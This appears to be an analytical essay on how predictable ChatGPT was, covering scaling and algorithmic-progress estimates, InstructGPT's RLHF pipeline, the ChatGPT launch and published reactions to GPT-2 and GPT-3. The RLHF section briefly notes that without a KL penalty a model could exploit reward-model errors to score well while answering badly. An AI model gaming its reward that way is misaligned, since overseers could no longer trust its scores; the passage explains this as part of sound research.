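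People also mean different things by "scale". In 2023 Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper wrote in their newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that scale had been "by far the biggest factor" in the improvement of language models. They called the rest "schlep", the tedious work of turning a model into a product. But they counted more efficient training as part of scale, while other researchers have measured efficiency separately.

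### Better methods of pre-training

Researchers usually measure a better method by how much compute it saves. A method that reaches the same loss with half the compute is equivalent to doubling the compute.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard sets of text. They started with a scaling law that has one term for model size and one for data, then let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

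L = A / (N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and Y is the year of publication, counted from a reference year Y₀. The rates a and b describe how fast methods improve, and the other letters are fitted constants. The best fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

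At that rate, better methods would have had the same effect as increasing training compute about 40-fold over the 45 months from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, with an interval of 9-fold to about 1,000-fold. Actual training compute rose roughly 1,600-fold. If growth is counted in doublings, better methods would account for about a third of the combined growth, with a range of 23% to 48%.

A third is probably too high for these models. The rate is an average over eleven years, and Ho and colleagues say their approach can't give reliable figures for short periods. The approach also can't separate the effect of better methods from that of better-chosen training text.

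The share for methods was much smaller in comparisons of specific models. These comparisons used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that introduces the changes one at a time (more parameters, more data, better use of each), in every possible order, and averages how much each change improves the predictions. From an early transformer of 2018 to GPT-3, larger models and more data accounted for 93% of the improvement, and better methods for 7%. For DeepMind's Gopher, the split was 87% to 13%.

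In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the specific inventions behind the savings. They trained small models with and without various improvements and found that most saved less than half the compute. Two changes saved much more, and their savings grew with scale. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, to the transformer. The other was the Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and the amount of training text.

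In an extrapolation to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the switch to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7, and all other measured changes together by 2.6. But GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the first saving can't be part of the jump from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, which leaves a factor of about ten. Even that may be too high, because DeepMind published the Chinchilla correction in March 2022, too late for GPT-3, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether GPT-3.5 followed it.

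This also suggests that some of the apparent progress in methods after 2019 came from scale. A transformer's lead over an LSTM grows as both get more compute, even without any new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that one series of ever larger transformers would appear to become 63% more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient compared with ordinary transformers.

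Their own extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer they trained had only 29 million parameters. They also couldn't explain a factor of 6.5 in the total gain estimated by the 2024 study. That factor might come from better data or from small errors in their measured slopes. If all of it arose after GPT-2, methods would have had the same effect as about 60 times more compute, instead of ten.

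Finnveden's comparison points towards the low end, since PaLM's average score was right on the trend from GPT-3 despite two years of better methods.

### Estimates for later years

A more recent estimate of algorithmic progress is higher, but it mostly describes the period after ChatGPT. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores on 38 benchmarks into one measure of capability. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of six a year, with a range of 1 to 50. The range is wide mainly because it is uncertain how much capability improves with extra compute, which the paper estimates from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, released in 2023 and 2024.

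| Source | Years covered | Basis | Yearly saving in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012 to 2023 | loss of published models | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012 to 2023 | small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | models up to 2025, calibrated on 2023 and 2024 | benchmark scores | 6-fold (1 to 50) |

None of these covers only 2019 to 2022. There is no good reason to apply the sixfold rate to those 45 months, because the later models benefited from techniques that OpenAI didn't have when it built ChatGPT, such as training models to reason at length before they answer. Applying it would imply that better methods were worth a more than 800-fold increase in compute, about twenty times the central estimate from the 2024 study.

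OpenAI's own figures don't show how much of the jump came from scale either. In November 2026, the company published the loss of 13 of its models on text from its internal codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) notes that the series begins with GPT-3.5, where the jump from GPT-2 ends.

In December, Jared Kaplan, who worked on OpenAI's scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published a loss curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). That doesn't fill the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 either. Kaplan also points out that pre-training loss doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning, which teaches models to be helpful assistants, among other things. So even a loss curve going back to GPT-2 would leave out part of what made ChatGPT useful.

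### Training on code

The contribution of code is the hardest to estimate. In 2021 OpenAI released Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on public code, and it later said the GPT-3.5 models were trained on a mixture of text and code. Training on code very likely helped ChatGPT write programs, and it may have helped with reasoning too.

OpenAI has never released a version of GPT-3.5 trained without code, so outsiders can't separate the effect of code from the effect of more compute. A forecaster at the end of 2021 could have known about Codex and expected a general assistant to write some working programs. In February 2019, the only hint was the code on some of the web pages in GPT-2's training set.

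### How OpenAI made InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned a model that continues text into one that usually does what users ask. The company started with GPT-3 models of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and hired about 40 contractors.

The contractors first wrote examples of good answers. The training set had about 13,000 prompts, some written by the contractors and others typed by OpenAI's customers into a test page. At first, the contractors had to make up most of the instructions, because people seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate the answers, using ordinary next-token training.

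Next, the contractors ranked answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts they saw between four and nine answers from the models and put them in order. Ranking nine answers settles 36 separate comparisons, so this is an efficient way to use a person's time. OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score r. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, its loss was:

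loss = −ln σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that people will prefer the first answer. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if the first answer scores two points higher, it is 88%. Training raises the score of the answer the contractors chose relative to the other answer's score.

The last step was reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model wrote answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. It maximized this quantity:

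r(x, y) − β × ln(p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x))

Here p_new is the probability that the model now gives to answer y, and p_old is the probability it gave after the first step. The second term penalizes drifting away from the earlier model, and β sets its strength. Without the penalty, the model could learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model and produce answers that score well but read badly. OpenAI also mixed in some ordinary pre-training, because reinforcement learning alone made the model worse on several standard tests.

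All this took little compute. For the largest model, the first step took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

OpenAI tested the models on prompts from customers whose data it hadn't used in training. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to get it to follow instructions. They also preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time to the version trained only to imitate written answers, so the ranking and reinforcement learning improved on imitation alone.

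Most surprisingly, the contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had the better prompt.

These tests may have been biased, because the people judging the answers had also supplied training data, and many of the prompts came from customers already using an early InstructGPT. But a separate group of contractors had much the same preferences, and so did the original group on prompts written for GPT-3. InstructGPT still made silly mistakes. For example, when it was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it listed several theories.

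### Did method matter more than size?

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF made models more helpful to users than a 100-fold increase in size did. Their small InstructGPT model had fewer parameters than GPT-2, and its pre-training took about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is within the margin of error of the estimate for GPT-2. So a model on GPT-2's scale, with newer training data and the right fine-tuning, gave answers that people preferred to GPT-3's. If that preference is a fair measure of progress, the main thing OpenAI lacked in 2019 was the right training method.

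The other view is that RLHF only drew out what pre-training had put in. Planned Obsolescence describes RLHF as getting the model to use its existing knowledge to answer questions instead of imitating the internet. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a more general version of this view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), writing that the various techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pre-training.

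Some of the best evidence that the model's abilities came from pretraining comes from InstructGPT. Its fine-tuning data was more than 96% English and contained very little code, but it could often follow instructions in French and explain what a piece of code did. It can't have learned French or programming from a handful of examples. GPT-3 could also do these things, but less reliably. It answered one question about a program about half the time, and in the published sample it wrote a list of multiple-choice options instead. Benchmark scores also fell during reinforcement learning, which is hard to explain if that stage was the source of the model's abilities.

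*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested this more directly. It gave models a sentence and feedback to remove offensive words from it, then counted how often they succeeded.

| Parameters | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| about 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| about 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| about 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

Performance on this task depended heavily on model size and very little on fine-tuning. The small InstructGPT model that people preferred to GPT-3 succeeded one time in forty, while GPT-3 succeeded more than one time in three.

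So people sometimes preferred the less capable model. More than half of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where a model that attempts the task will easily beat one that strays from it. Truthfulness fits the same pattern. On a test of questions that invite common falsehoods, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than an untuned model of the same size.

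Fine-tuning can do more than this in principle. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied recent public models that reason before answering. Among models with the same pre-training loss, capability rose about half as fast over time as it did for the best public models overall. Much of the recent progress therefore seems to come from something other than lower pre-training loss. But these models had far more elaborate post-training than InstructGPT, whose post-training used under 2% of GPT-3's compute.

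Scale therefore explains ChatGPT's abilities better than its usability. A forecaster who tracked only compute would have had a reasonable basis for predicting what the model could do, but would have missed the inexpensive step that let ordinary people use those abilities.

### How foreseeable RLHF was

RLHF was older than GPT-2. Ouyang and colleagues recount that researchers including Paul Christiano developed it in 2017 to train simple simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Others had used human feedback in machine translation by 2018. A well-read forecaster in February 2019 could have known the basic idea, but would have had to guess that it would work on a model like GPT-2 and for almost any request.

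By mid-2020 that guess was much easier. In 2019 OpenAI researchers led by Daniel Ziegler had used RLHF to make a language model continue text in a chosen style and summarize articles. In 2020 a team led by Nisan Stiennon worked on summaries using essentially the same three steps that OpenAI later used for InstructGPT. In 2021 another group at OpenAI used the method to summarize whole books.

InstructGPT widened the range of tasks. People can agree fairly well on what makes a good summary, and pairs of researchers in the 2020 project did so 73% of the time. InstructGPT's contractors ranked a mix of stories, advice and answers about code, yet they also agreed about 73% of the time, and what the model learned carried over to kinds of request that were rare in the training data. It wasn't obvious beforehand that such mixed rankings could teach a model something coherent.

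A forecaster didn't need to predict that RLHF in particular would work. By the end of 2021, Google had fine-tuned a model on datasets rewritten as instructions, and another project had produced a similar collection called T0. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on each of these datasets. The resulting models were better than plain GPT-3 and about as good as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, though people preferred InstructGPT to either of them almost 80% of the time. Training GPT-3 to imitate answers written by people worked better than using either dataset, and it required no reinforcement learning. Since several methods already helped, it was likely that at least one would make the models follow instructions reasonably well.

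Forecasters could extrapolate trends in compute and loss, but they still had no trend for how well models followed instructions. They had to read a few papers and judge that the approach would spread. Even someone watching OpenAI's products might have missed it, because InstructGPT came from the company's alignment team, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend.

### The launch of ChatGPT

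Much of the public evidence about the decision to launch ChatGPT comes from court filings in a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk. The technology news site GeekWire reviewed the filings, but the record is partial because Musk's side chose the exhibits to support its case.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the release as a "research preview" that used existing technology. He said the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but admitted that he probably hadn't emailed its members about this release. Two board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they found out about the release from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen that way. Toner said she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not knowing much.

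OpenAI seems to have badly underestimated demand for ChatGPT. In January 2023 Altman told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the company was "just so out of capacity" and was giving users a bad experience. About two weeks later he said that ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, the most it could handle, and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up.

The figure of 100 million users in two months and the figure for daily users measure different things, so they don't conflict. ChatGPT became the fastest-growing consumer application up to that time. Even a forecaster who correctly predicted a popular chatbot and estimated its growth from earlier hits would have guessed too low.

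### Whether input trends could have predicted adoption

InstructGPT came out ten months before ChatGPT and used much the same technology, but only a small community of researchers and developers used it. This makes comparing the two close to a natural experiment. According to Planned Obsolescence, the products differed essentially in presentation, user experience and marketing. OpenAI's test page for InstructGPT had sliders and settings with names like "temperature" and "frequency penalty", which were useful to experts but intimidating to everyone else, while ChatGPT had a box to type in.

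That account slightly overstates the role of the web page. ChatGPT was also free, OpenAI had tuned it for conversation, and it ran on GPT-3.5, which may have used eight times as much training compute as GPT-3. But under Kaplan's law, an eightfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 10%, and no published trend would have let anyone predict a hundred million users from that drop.

By April 2022, Google had trained PaLM with about as much compute as GPT-3.5 is estimated to have used, and in 2020 it had shown that its chatbot Meena could hold a sensible conversation. But it had not turned either into a free public chatbot by the time ChatGPT came out. Google and OpenAI had similar inputs but made different decisions, so a forecast based on inputs alone would have been wrong about one of them.

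Input trends could at best have suggested the earliest possible date for ChatGPT. GPT-3 existed by May 2020, and fine-tuning added less than 2% to its compute, so a lack of computing power did not rule out an instruction-following chatbot that year. It would have been worse than ChatGPT, but people might have liked it. From then on, the date depended on when OpenAI would work out the fine-tuning, decide that the risks of a public release were acceptable, and choose to build a simple web page. Two members of OpenAI's board learned the date only after the release. A forecaster in mid-2020 who knew the exact compute of every future model would still have had little reason to choose late 2022 over 2021 or 2024.

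The number of available chips partly determined how many people could use ChatGPT soon after its release. OpenAI had room for 6 million users a day and turned away 50 million people. An outsider who knew OpenAI's chip supply could have estimated its capacity, but could not have used that to predict how many people would want to use ChatGPT.

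## Published reactions to GPT-2 and GPT-3

GPT-2 became famous in February 2019 mostly because OpenAI wouldn't release it. One headline called it an AI "too dangerous to release to the public". *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (Mitchell, 2019) reports that some researchers applauded OpenAI's caution, while others called it a publicity stunt.

Published reactions to GPT-2 and GPT-3 show how informed readers interpreted the early evidence before they knew about ChatGPT. The record is lopsided because people with strong opinions write more, and later readers mostly link to posts that turned out to be very right or very wrong. Many of the writers were also asking whether the models understood language, which is a different question from whether a later model would be useful.

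### The launch of GPT-2

At launch, OpenAI released only the smallest of its four GPT-2 models, for fear of misuse. In May 2019 it adopted a policy of staged release, publishing one size at a time and observing the effects. That month it published the 345-million-parameter model and shared the two largest with selected partners in AI and security. By August it had published the next size up. In *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019), the company said it planned to release the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or actual misuse led it to reconsider.

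In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University published their own full-size copy of GPT-2, which they had trained using student research credits on Google's cloud. OpenAI released the original in November. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, it acknowledged that larger language models had come out since August and said it was completing the staged release to give other developers a test case. The students' copy showed that GPT-2 could be reproduced without secret methods, so one company could not keep such models off the internet for long by withholding its own.

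The most famous of OpenAI's hand-picked samples was a news story about scientists discovering talking unicorns, with quotes, a named researcher and the tone of a real press release. But the model's scores on tasks it had not trained for were mostly poor. Radford and colleagues tested its translation with BLEU, which scores a translation by how much it overlaps with human ones. From English to French, GPT-2 scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. From French to English it scored 11.5, compared with 33.5 for the best system that had also learned without translated examples. It correctly answered 4% of a set of factual questions, while systems that could look things up correctly answered 30% to 50%.

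GPT-2 translated French too poorly to be useful in 2019, but it was surprising that it could translate any at all. OpenAI had tried to remove foreign-language pages from the training text, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained, about 500 times less than unsupervised translation systems normally used.

OpenAI reasoned that tasks like translation are part of predicting text in general, so the scores should rise with more compute and data.

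### What early readers saw

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a popular blog, thought GPT-2 was a step towards general intelligence. In *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019), he started from the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next, and forms concepts because they improve its predictions. Someone who hears chirping might form the concept of a bird, which would also let them predict that a winged animal is nearby and that the chirping will stop if they shoot it. GPT-2 also learned by predicting, so he thought it might form concepts in a similar way. He argued that its stories resembled dreams because a dreaming brain is also making predictions.

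*By far, the greatest danger of Artificial Intelligence*, a post on another blog, quotes his half-joking conclusion that "a brain running at 5% capacity" was about as good as the best AI of 2019. If he was right about the brain, prediction can in principle produce intelligence. But the theory doesn't show whether predicting text is enough, or how much bigger a model would have to be, so nobody could use it to predict a date.

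In a forum post, *Implications of GPT-2*, another reader imagined a later version writing one side of a conversation while a human judge wrote the other. This came closer to ChatGPT, which works in much the same way, though the reader was thinking about using the model for AI safety research.

In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019), the blogger Sarah Constantin was impressed that OpenAI's samples all looked normal when she skimmed them, but wrote that they stopped making sense when she concentrated. In the unicorn story, the scientist names the animals "Ovid's Unicorn" after their distinctive horn, which makes no sense, and the animals then have four horns. In a *Lord of the Rings* sample, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. Some of her acquaintances could not find anything wrong with the samples even when asked to look.

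She concluded that GPT-2 could pass a Turing test "against humans on autopilot", meaning that people who weren't paying attention would take its writing for a person's. She thought deliberate reasoning was still generally beyond machine learning. She also quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that a lot of student essays and polite conversation consist of words that usually go together, with little thought behind them.

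Constantin worried mainly about fake news, but her observation also suggested that there could be a market for a model that produces skimmable text. If much of what people write is meant for skimming, such a model could save them a lot of work. Neither she nor her commenters predicted this. One commenter guessed that if scaling up statistical methods was enough for general AI, it might arrive relatively soon, in 75 years.

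### Fluency without a model of the world

In 2019, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell prompted a half-size version of GPT-2 with the false claim that vaccines cause autism. After several tries she got an articulate and alarming passage that cited two real scientific papers, neither about vaccines or autism. The passage first agreed with the claim and later contradicted it. On another run the model wrote that boiling water turns into iced water.

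OpenAI had listed "world modeling failures" among GPT-2's faults, such as writing about fires burning under water. Mitchell thought this description was too generous because GPT-2 had no model of the world to fail. She argued that people understand language by drawing on knowledge of the world that even the best machines lacked. When people hear that Susan went to the doctor and got a flu shot, for example, they know without being told that there was a needle, that it hurt a bit, and that Susan wanted to avoid the flu.

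Her best evidence came from Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", "they" means the lions, but if the last word is "meaty", "they" means the zebras. GPT-2 got about 70% of these right, a record at the time. But the words "lions" and "predators" often occur near each other, so a program can get this one right without knowing who ate whom. When researchers at the Allen Institute for AI wrote new questions without such clues, GPT-2 scored 51%, about the same as guessing.

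This was good evidence about GPT-2, but it poorly predicted how later models would perform. The next year, GPT-3 scored about 78% on the harder set when given a few examples.

Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told *The New Yorker* in October 2019 that if a machine like GPT-2 could predict the next word perfectly, "that would be the equivalent of understanding". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020) that prediction is only one part of comprehension, since people regularly understand sentences they could not have predicted. He wrote that understanding depends on working out what a sentence means and keeping track of people, objects and events as a story goes on.

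This disagreement matters less for forecasting than it seems. If someone in a text puts two trophies on a table and then adds another, a model must somehow arrive at "three" to predict the total reliably. A model that predicts better will give more correct answers, whether or not that counts as understanding.

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued more generally in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that no amount of text could teach a language model meaning. They defined meaning as the link between the form of language, its marks or sounds, and what a speaker is trying to communicate. Because a language model trains only on form, they argued, its training data doesn't contain the link to anything outside the text.

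They illustrated this with a thought experiment about a clever octopus. Two people, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, but it has never seen the things they describe. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it has nothing useful to offer.

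Bender and Koller's argument is weakest where it infers that a model with no access to the world can't give a useful answer. The web contains a lot of advice about bears, and a model trained on enough of it can give sensible instructions, even if Bender and Koller are right that the model doesn't know what a bear is.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) reported that GPT-2 failed to complete "Three plus five equals" and argued that the problem was beyond any model trained purely on text. The paper came out at a conference in July 2020, weeks after OpenAI had reported that GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit additions right.

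### What later models did with Marcus's prompts

Marcus credited GPT-2 with writing fluently, staying on topic and handling typos. It also gave the correct answer that someone who grew up in Athens probably speaks fluent Greek. But it often got simple questions wrong, and its answers changed from one run to the next. Its accuracy was about 20.6% on a trial benchmark he had introduced in December 2019.

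In 2022, Alexander put nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed into an advanced version of GPT-3 and reported the results in *My Bet*.

| Prompt | GPT-2's answer | Later GPT-3's answer | Alexander's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, plus another | five | three | right |
| Four plates with one cookie on each | 24 | 4 | right |
| Grew up in Mykonos, speaks fluent | Creole | Greek | right |
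| Grew up in Hamburg, speaks fluent | English | German | right |
| Drinking hydrochloric acid by the bottle | you get sick of it fast | you will probably die | right |
| Grew up in Trenton, speaks fluent | Spanish | Spanish | arguable |
| Dropping an anvil on your foot | it will tend to cramp | it will tend to bleed | arguable |
| Left keys in a pub and went home | the keys are on a genie in England | the keys are in my purse | wrong |
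| A bottle breaks and all the water comes out, leaving | 6 to 8 drops of beer | a third of a liter of water | wrong |

That makes five to seven right out of nine. Alexander also tried similar questions of his own, to check that OpenAI hadn't added Marcus's examples to the training data.

Part of the gain could be luck. Alexander retested prompts that GPT-2 had already failed, so even GPT-2 would probably have got some right on a second try. If it had a 20.6% chance of getting each one right, as on Marcus's benchmark, it would get about two of the nine right on average, and five or more only about 2% of the time. The improvement was probably real, but the test was very small and one enthusiastic person graded it.

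Marcus had meanwhile written a second critique, of the original GPT-3, with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In one of their prompts, someone accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." Alexander ran six of these prompts through the newer model and scored it 4.5 out of 6.

He concluded that Marcus's lists of failures were a poor guide to what the next model would fail at. He added that Marcus might still be right that these models lacked some essential kind of intelligence, but that the examples didn't show it, because newer models tended to get each one right within a year or two.

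Marcus replied that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 and more likely to get any given question right, but he saw no reason to think the underlying fault was gone. He thought the newer models had simply seen more examples of how people use words and still had no model of the world, so anyone who tried could find new mistakes. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty within a day of getting GPT-4. Alexander declined the bet because he also expected them to find plenty.

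The broken bottle example in the table supports Marcus, because the newer model wrote fluent arithmetic about a bottle that was both empty and a third full. But a mistake like this doesn't prove that a whole faculty is missing. Although Alexander tested only one five-year-old, her result is a fair counterexample. She got 73% of the questions right, compared with 63% for GPT-3, and nobody thinks a five-year-old has no model of the world.

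Marcus's claim that GPT-2 didn't understand language is compatible with almost any amount of commercial success. He and Davis even wrote that GPT-3 could produce entertaining surrealist fiction and that "other commercial applications may emerge as well". Their practical complaint was that "you can never really trust what it says", which was also true of ChatGPT.

In January 2020, Marcus wrote that GPT-2's weaknesses, given the resources behind it, were a clear sign that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. Whether that was good advice depended on what further investment in the same approach would achieve, and a list of one model's mistakes can't show that. To estimate the rate of improvement, he would have needed to run his prompts on several sizes of GPT-2.

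### The GPT-3 paper

Some GPT-2 enthusiasts were unimpressed by the GPT-3 paper. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who worked with language models and had built a chatbot on GPT-2, argued in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (2020) that GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2". He wrote that GPT-2 had shown that making a transformer much bigger produced remarkable results, and that by May 2020 everyone knew this.

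He also doubted that few-shot prompting achieved much, and he saw the paper as a long list of middling benchmark scores. In one graph, scores on a set of language-understanding tests rose when the prompt included one example instead of none, then stayed nearly flat with more examples. To him, that didn't look like a model learning as it went along. For arithmetic, OpenAI had put 50 solved problems in the prompt, and he couldn't see what the fiftieth would teach a model that the first 49 hadn't.

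The result he found most interesting was one the paper covered only briefly. OpenAI's researchers told GPT-3 that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, then asked it to use the word in a sentence, and it wrote a good one. It succeeded with all six made-up words they tried. Linguists give children similar tests, and earlier language models had struggled with them. He was baffled that OpenAI had carefully measured about 40 duller tasks but had hardly measured this one.

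Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the readers who disagreed in the comments on nostalgebraist's post, pointed out that OpenAI had predicted in 2019 that scaling up would produce more impressive and general abilities, and had now confirmed it. nostalgebraist answered that he had also expected the trend to continue. But readers who expected this could still learn something from the confirmation. One commenter, who had half expected some hidden catch to stop the scaling, went from 60% to 90% confident that language models could be scaled up after reading the paper.

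Commentators also argued about whether few-shot prompting would ever be practical. nostalgebraist said that in his own work, he got better results by spending a few days preparing training examples for a specific task than by anything he could do without them. One critic thought this missed the point, since the GPT-3 paper was about where the trend was heading, but agreed that GPT-3 "quite obviously" had no practical applications yet. Within weeks, OpenAI was letting developers build products on GPT-3.

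The benchmarks may also have understated what GPT-3 could do. nostalgebraist cited a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3's score barely improved with model size, so he thought scaling was unlikely to close the gap with fine-tuned models. Another commenter reported that someone had closed half the gap by rewording the prompt.

Opinions of GPT-3 improved once people could try it themselves. After a week with it, the writer Gwern Branwen reported in *GPT-3 Creative Writing* (2020) that chatting with it felt "uncannily like chatting with a human" and that it could handle parody and abstraction in ways he had never seen from GPT-2. In his essay *Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), he urged people to read the samples because benchmark graphs gave little sense of what the model was like. But Branwen was an enthusiast who had worked out how to get the best from GPT-3, so his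 impressions are a weaker guide to how well it would suit most people, who wanted something that worked the first time.

### Writers who changed their minds

Looking back, nostalgebraist still endorsed most of his criticism of the GPT-3 paper. He took back his claim that it was about the least interesting transformer paper imaginable, because it was worth finding out what happens at a much larger scale, even if the answer is "nothing especially novel". He had also treated it as settled that big transformers are basically like small ones, when people still disagreed about that.

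He knew the technology far better than most people, but he misjudged what OpenAI wanted to do with it. He admitted he had assumed that nobody would seriously use few-shot prompting and that OpenAI was only demonstrating something about the model. OpenAI's decision to sell access to GPT-3 "blindsided" him. When he reread the GPT-2 paper, he saw that OpenAI had been serious about prompting in 2019 too.

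In 2019 he had thought that the transformer might be specially suited to language, but OpenAI's 2020 scaling experiments made it seem more plausible to him that older kinds of network would behave like GPT-2 if they had far more compute and data. The experiments also showed similar patterns for images, video and mathematics.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and machines, also reversed his view of AI. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023), he had energetically criticized GPT-2 and GPT-3, and many people trusted his judgment of their limits. In a 2023 interview quoted in *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, he said that the unexpected progress had caught him "off guard" and that watching some of his core beliefs collapse was traumatic.

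The performance of ChatGPT and similar systems changed Douglas Hofstadter's mind. He had made a similar mistake in 1979, when he predicted that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster would be intelligent enough to get bored of chess and prefer poetry. The program that eventually beat the world champion could only play chess. Both times, he assumed that a machine would need something like a whole human mind to do a task that people find hard. Much of the skepticism about GPT-2 rested on the same assumption about conversation.

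Hofstadter's change of mind was only partial. He had been voicing fears about AI in private since at least 2014, and although he had changed his mind about how powerful the systems could become, he still didn't think people should trust them. *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (The Decoder, July 2023) quoted him as saying that it was "a deep mistake" to treat systems that know only text as perfectly reliable authorities on the world.

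### Which reactions were forecasts

Alexander's theory of the brain and Constantin's account of skimming can't be scored, because neither implied that anything in particular would happen by 2022. The writers in the table gave no deadlines, but their reactions can still be checked against what had happened by then.

| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2019 | Scores on untrained tasks will rise with more compute and data | Right |
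| Mitchell, November 2019 | More layers and better data will not be enough for a computer that can converse fluently | Mostly wrong |
| Marcus, January 2020 | Predicting words is not enough to hold a real conversation | Mostly wrong |
| nostalgebraist, May 2020 | Fine-tuned models will keep beating few-shot prompting on most tasks | Right |
| nostalgebraist, May 2020 | Few-shot prompting will not be a practical tool | Wrong within weeks |
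| Bender and Koller, July 2020 | No model trained only on text will learn simple addition | Wrong before it came out |
| Marcus, 2022 | He and Davis will find many mistakes in GPT-4 within a day | Safe, since Alexander expected it too |

Mitchell's prediction was the clearest. She considered whether more layers and more data might be enough to produce a computer people can talk to, as on *Star Trek*, without real understanding, and wrote, "I would bet against this." Two months later Google's Meena, trained only on prediction, came within seven points of the human score for small talk. ChatGPT needed human feedback as well as scale, so she could argue that she didn't strictly lose the bet. But the feedback step took few resources and didn't involve the kind of world model she thought was missing.

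nostalgebraist's two predictions show how someone could be right about the technology and wrong about the product. People did prefer InstructGPT to a well-prompted GPT-3, so fine-tuning won, as he expected. He thought of fine-tuning as something a specialist does for one task at a time. OpenAI fine-tuned one model to follow instructions in general, and its users never had to prepare any training data.

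The skeptics described GPT-2 accurately but wrongly treated its faults as limits of the method, even though the GPT-2 paper showed several abilities improving with model size. The optimists were right about the direction of progress, but most of their predictions were too vague to be useful. Nobody in either group predicted a free chatbot with a hundred million users.

Marcus mentioned in passing one small sign of public demand. Although GPT-2 could not reliably count objects such as trophies, the role-playing game *AI Dungeon 2*, then still built on it, let players type whatever they liked and by January 2020 was raising $16,000 a month from fans.

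## Private records of laboratories and investors

Lawsuits have made public some emails from the people who ran or funded the AI laboratories. With money and careers at stake, they had more to lose from a wrong prediction than someone writing a blog post. Several of them expected spending on computing to rise sharply, and a few expected good chatbots within one to three years. But nobody in the published emails predicted that a free chatbot would become popular with the public.

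Most of the emails come from Elon Musk's lawsuit, in which he argued that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. OpenAI (2024), in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, published its own selection to argue that Musk had wanted a for-profit company too. Neither side was trying to show who had foreseen ChatGPT, so the emails include bad forecasts as well as good ones. Later testimony and interviews are weaker evidence, because by then the speakers knew the outcome and often had a company or a reputation to defend.

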